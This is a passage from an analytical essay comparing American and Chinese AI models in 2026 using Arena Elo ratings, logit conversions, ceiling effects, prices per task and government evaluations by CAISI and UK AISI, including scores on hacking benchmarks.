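Comparing the prices of two models requires no curve if they do equally well on the same tasks. AISI compared costs, at the developers' advertised prices, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The models that were months behind in ability cost less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

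Dollars have a true zero and equal units, so these ratios don't depend on any scale of capability. But they depend on each company's profit margin, and they apply only to tasks both models can do reliably, which are likely to be the easier ones. On harder tasks, a cheap model may need several attempts for each success, which reduces its price advantage. If it never succeeds, there is no price to compare. Comparing the prices of models with unequal scores requires estimating what the missing capability is worth, and Zhu's price index showed how much that estimate can change between two scales that rank models almost identically.

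## Has the gap between American and Chinese models closed?

In 2026, American models still led on most tests where a lead could show, usually by about four to eight months. Yet of two reports published a few weeks apart that spring, one stated that the gap had closed and the other included a chart in which it was widening. The results differ because the reports used different formulas and different tests.

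### The 2.7% lead

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that the gap has "effectively closed". Its evidence is two Elo ratings based on users' votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The lead is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

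That percentage means very little, because Elo ratings have no true zero. The Arena adds 1,000 points to every rating. Without them, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the same lead would be 8.4%, although the predicted result of every vote would stay the same.

Under the Elo formula, the 39-point lead means the American model should win about 56% of its votes against the Chinese one, or five for every four it loses.

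The Arena lead was once much larger. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points in May 2023, while the best Chinese model scored fewer than 1,000. That difference implies that GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of the votes between them. But the gap had stopped narrowing by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind. A year later, it was almost eight times as large by Stanford HAI's own measure.

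The ratings also give a rough estimate of the lag in time. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, gaining 39 points takes about five months, and a five-month lag sounds much less like a closed gap than a 2.7% difference does.

Other percentages in the news aren't comparable with Stanford's 2.7%. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Combining these figures with Stanford's would make the gap appear to close in March, reopen in May and close again by the autumn.

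If the 6% is a share of the leader's test score, the follower makes 24% more mistakes than the leader when the leader scores 80%, and more than twice as many when the leader scores 95%.

### How much could a ceiling explain?

The 2025 AI Index reported a similar trend in benchmark scores. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH (competition mathematics), and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval (short programming tasks).

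Suppose the American lead in logits never changed, and the gap in points narrowed only because scores approached the ceiling. A 17.5-point lead is at least 0.71 logits, and it is exactly that when one score is as far above 50% as the other is below. For a lead of 0.71 logits to be only 0.3 points a year later, the Chinese model would have to score 99.4%.

| Test | Smallest lead at the end of 2023 | Score the Chinese model would need a year later |
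|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.71 logits | 99.4% |
| MATH | 0.99 logits | 97.4% |
| HumanEval | 1.31 logits | 94.9% |

If the lead at the start was larger than this minimum, the required scores are even higher. A score of 99.4% on MMLU is practically impossible because of the faulty questions. With a ceiling of 93.5% instead of 100%, the Chinese model would still have needed about 92.9%, which means answering almost every sound question correctly. So Chinese models did catch up on MMLU, either because they became more capable or because their developers trained them more closely for the test. The required score on HumanEval is less extreme, and a ceiling could explain much more of the narrowing there.

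### Fourteen times the odds

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The model was the most capable Chinese one CAISI had tested.

It fitted the Rasch model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted abilities into Elo-style points, with 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

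GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% range is 11 to 18 times. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

The lead here is 12 times the 39 points on the Arena, but the two comparisons involve different models. Claude Opus 4.6, which appears in both sources, led DeepSeek's best model by 79 points on the Arena in March, and CAISI put it 199 points ahead of the newer V4 Pro. So its lead was two and a half times as large on solved tasks as in votes, even though DeepSeek had released a better model in the meantime.

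One possible reason is that many users ask questions that both models answer well. Suppose voters choose at random on 80% of questions, and the better model wins 80% of the votes on the rest. It then wins 56% of all votes, as it would with a 39-point lead, although its lead on the harder questions is 241 points. The Arena can therefore have something like a ceiling effect, even though its ratings have no maximum.

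The eight-month lag is the time since OpenAI released GPT-5, which performs about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5.5, the lead would have been 199 points instead of 460, but the lag would still have been eight months.

### The same scores in points and logits

CAISI also published the scores on nine benchmarks. The table uses the more precise figures from its July report where there are any.

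| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 70.5% | 32% | 38.5 | 1.62 |
| PortBench (software) | 78.0% | 43.8% | 34.2 | 1.51 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 1.49 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81.0% | 73.6% | 7.4 | 0.42 |
| FrontierScience | 79.0% | 73.5% | 5.5 | 0.30 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5% | 90.4% | 5.1 | 0.81 |
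| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7% | 95.7% | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97.1% | 2.9 | infinite |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0 | 0 |

The gap on ARC-AGI-2 is 11 times the gap on SMT 2025 in percentage points, but only 1.2 times as large in logits. Measured in logits, DeepSeek might be almost as far behind in mathematics as on abstract puzzles, although the percentages alone make it look as if it had nearly caught up in mathematics.

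The logit gap on SMT 2025 is far too uncertain to support that. The test has 58 problems, so a three-point difference is less than two problems. The May report rounded the scores to 99% and 96%, which makes the gap 1.42 logits instead of 1.23. The gap's 95% range runs from about 0 to 2.5. On PortBench the gap is a little larger, and the range is much narrower, from 1.0 to 2.0.

A ceiling doesn't explain why the gap is larger on ARC-AGI-2 than on FrontierScience. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on both, while DeepSeek scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 and 73.5% on FrontierScience. The range from 46% to 79% contains the range from 73.5% to 79%, so the ARC-AGI-2 gap is larger on every scale.

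None of the finite gaps in the table comes near the 2.65 logits that correspond to 460 points, partly because CAISI fitted its curve to results on individual tasks, while the table's gaps are between logits of whole test scores. Suppose DeepSeek solves 95% of the easy tasks that make up half of a test and 5% of the hard tasks that make up the other half, so it scores 50%. If GPT-5.5 has 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving each task, it solves 99.6% of the easy ones and 43% of the hard ones, and scores 71%. The gap between the test scores is then 0.90 logits, although the gap on each task is 2.65. Mixing easy and hard tasks shrinks the logit gap between test scores, so the table's gaps aren't comparable with CAISI's.

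### Public tests, private tests and votes

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference between those two months and CAISI's eight comes from the tests. It can't come from the scale, because both claims are about which earlier models V4 Pro matches.

Two of the nine benchmarks in the table aren't public. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks models to rewrite a program in another language, and ARC-AGI-2 has a set of puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. On these two, GPT-5.5's average lead is 34 points or 1.50 logits. On the public tests, leaving out OTIS-AIME because its gap in logits is infinite, the average lead is 10 points or 0.73 logits. The lead on the private tests is therefore 3.4 times as large as on the public tests when measured in points, and still 2.1 times as large in logits.

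These tests differ in more than secrecy. The largest gap in points is on the hacking challenges, which are public. DeepSeek did much worse on PortBench than on the public SWE-bench Verified, but PortBench involves rewriting a program, while SWE-bench Verified involves fixing a reported bug.

The same split had already appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025 by 93.1% to 91.8% and was half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, but on Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap between open and closed models as a single distance, because this hides which capabilities the open models have.

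CAISI's choice of tests has critics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the gap widens, with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap has stayed about the same. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select any based on results.

That is a good answer to the charge of dropping tests that turned out badly for American models, but it doesn't show that the original set was neutral. Weighting the five fields equally was also a choice. Abstract reasoning, for which the published table has only ARC-AGI-2, counted as much as all of mathematics, where DeepSeek was nearly level in points.

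The two charts may be consistent. If Chinese models stay eight months behind while the frontier speeds up, the American lead grows in capability points but stays at eight months.

The maximum score of 100 on Artificial Analysis's index doesn't seem to explain why the index is more favourable to Chinese models. American models are closer to that maximum, where progress looks slower, but when scaling01 converted the scores to logits to test this explanation, Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, still had faster peak rates of improvement than the American companies. The composition of the index may be responsible. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and scaling01 thinks developers can easily train for such visible targets. Other possible causes include training on the outputs of American models and the relative ease of following rather than leading.

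### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put a newer Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The apparent drop in the lag, from eight months in May to six in July, may reflect a change in the tests. The July results don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had been far behind, and they add ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks.

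Near the ceiling, CAISI's scores do not put the models in a plausible order. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on SMT 2025, 97.8% to 95.0%, but lost on PortBench, 41.7% to 80.1%. Small details of the set-up also matter a lot at these levels. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A five-point fall from 97.8% is 1.24 logits, as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on SMT 2025.

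Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* advertises "frontier performance" in coding, knowledge work and reasoning. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that K3 rivals Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, and quoted technology specialist Alvin Graylin, who put the remaining difference at 1% to 2% for nearly all customers.

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Counting wins requires no assumption about the scale, but the count depends on which tests are included. Of the 35, 24 test vision or agentic work, and none tests hacking or long documents. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot didn't include, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

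A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the best American models averaged 76%. The gap is 44 points, or 1.9 logits.

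ExploitBench gives partial credit for stages of an attack, the last of which is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If only complete attacks counted, the gap would be 49 points, not much more than with partial credit, but it would be infinite in logits or as a ratio of successes.

UK AISI and CAISI also ran AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the 11.5 steps between Kimi K3 and the best American models probably take more than twice as much work as the 6 between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed the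 whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models in earlier tests had managed six and seven.

These results cover only hacking, so they don't refute Moonshot's claims about coding. But they show that a list of 35 benchmarks can leave out the field where the gap is largest.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an American model within 93 days on one index, but was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Both can be true, because the time taken to match one model doesn't depend on how far the best models have since advanced.

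The latest test of its hacking ability gives a similar lag. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model with one that Anthropic released in June, about four months earlier. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed the hardest network, so the test could have missed a difference between them there. The institute judges that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July, when it estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.
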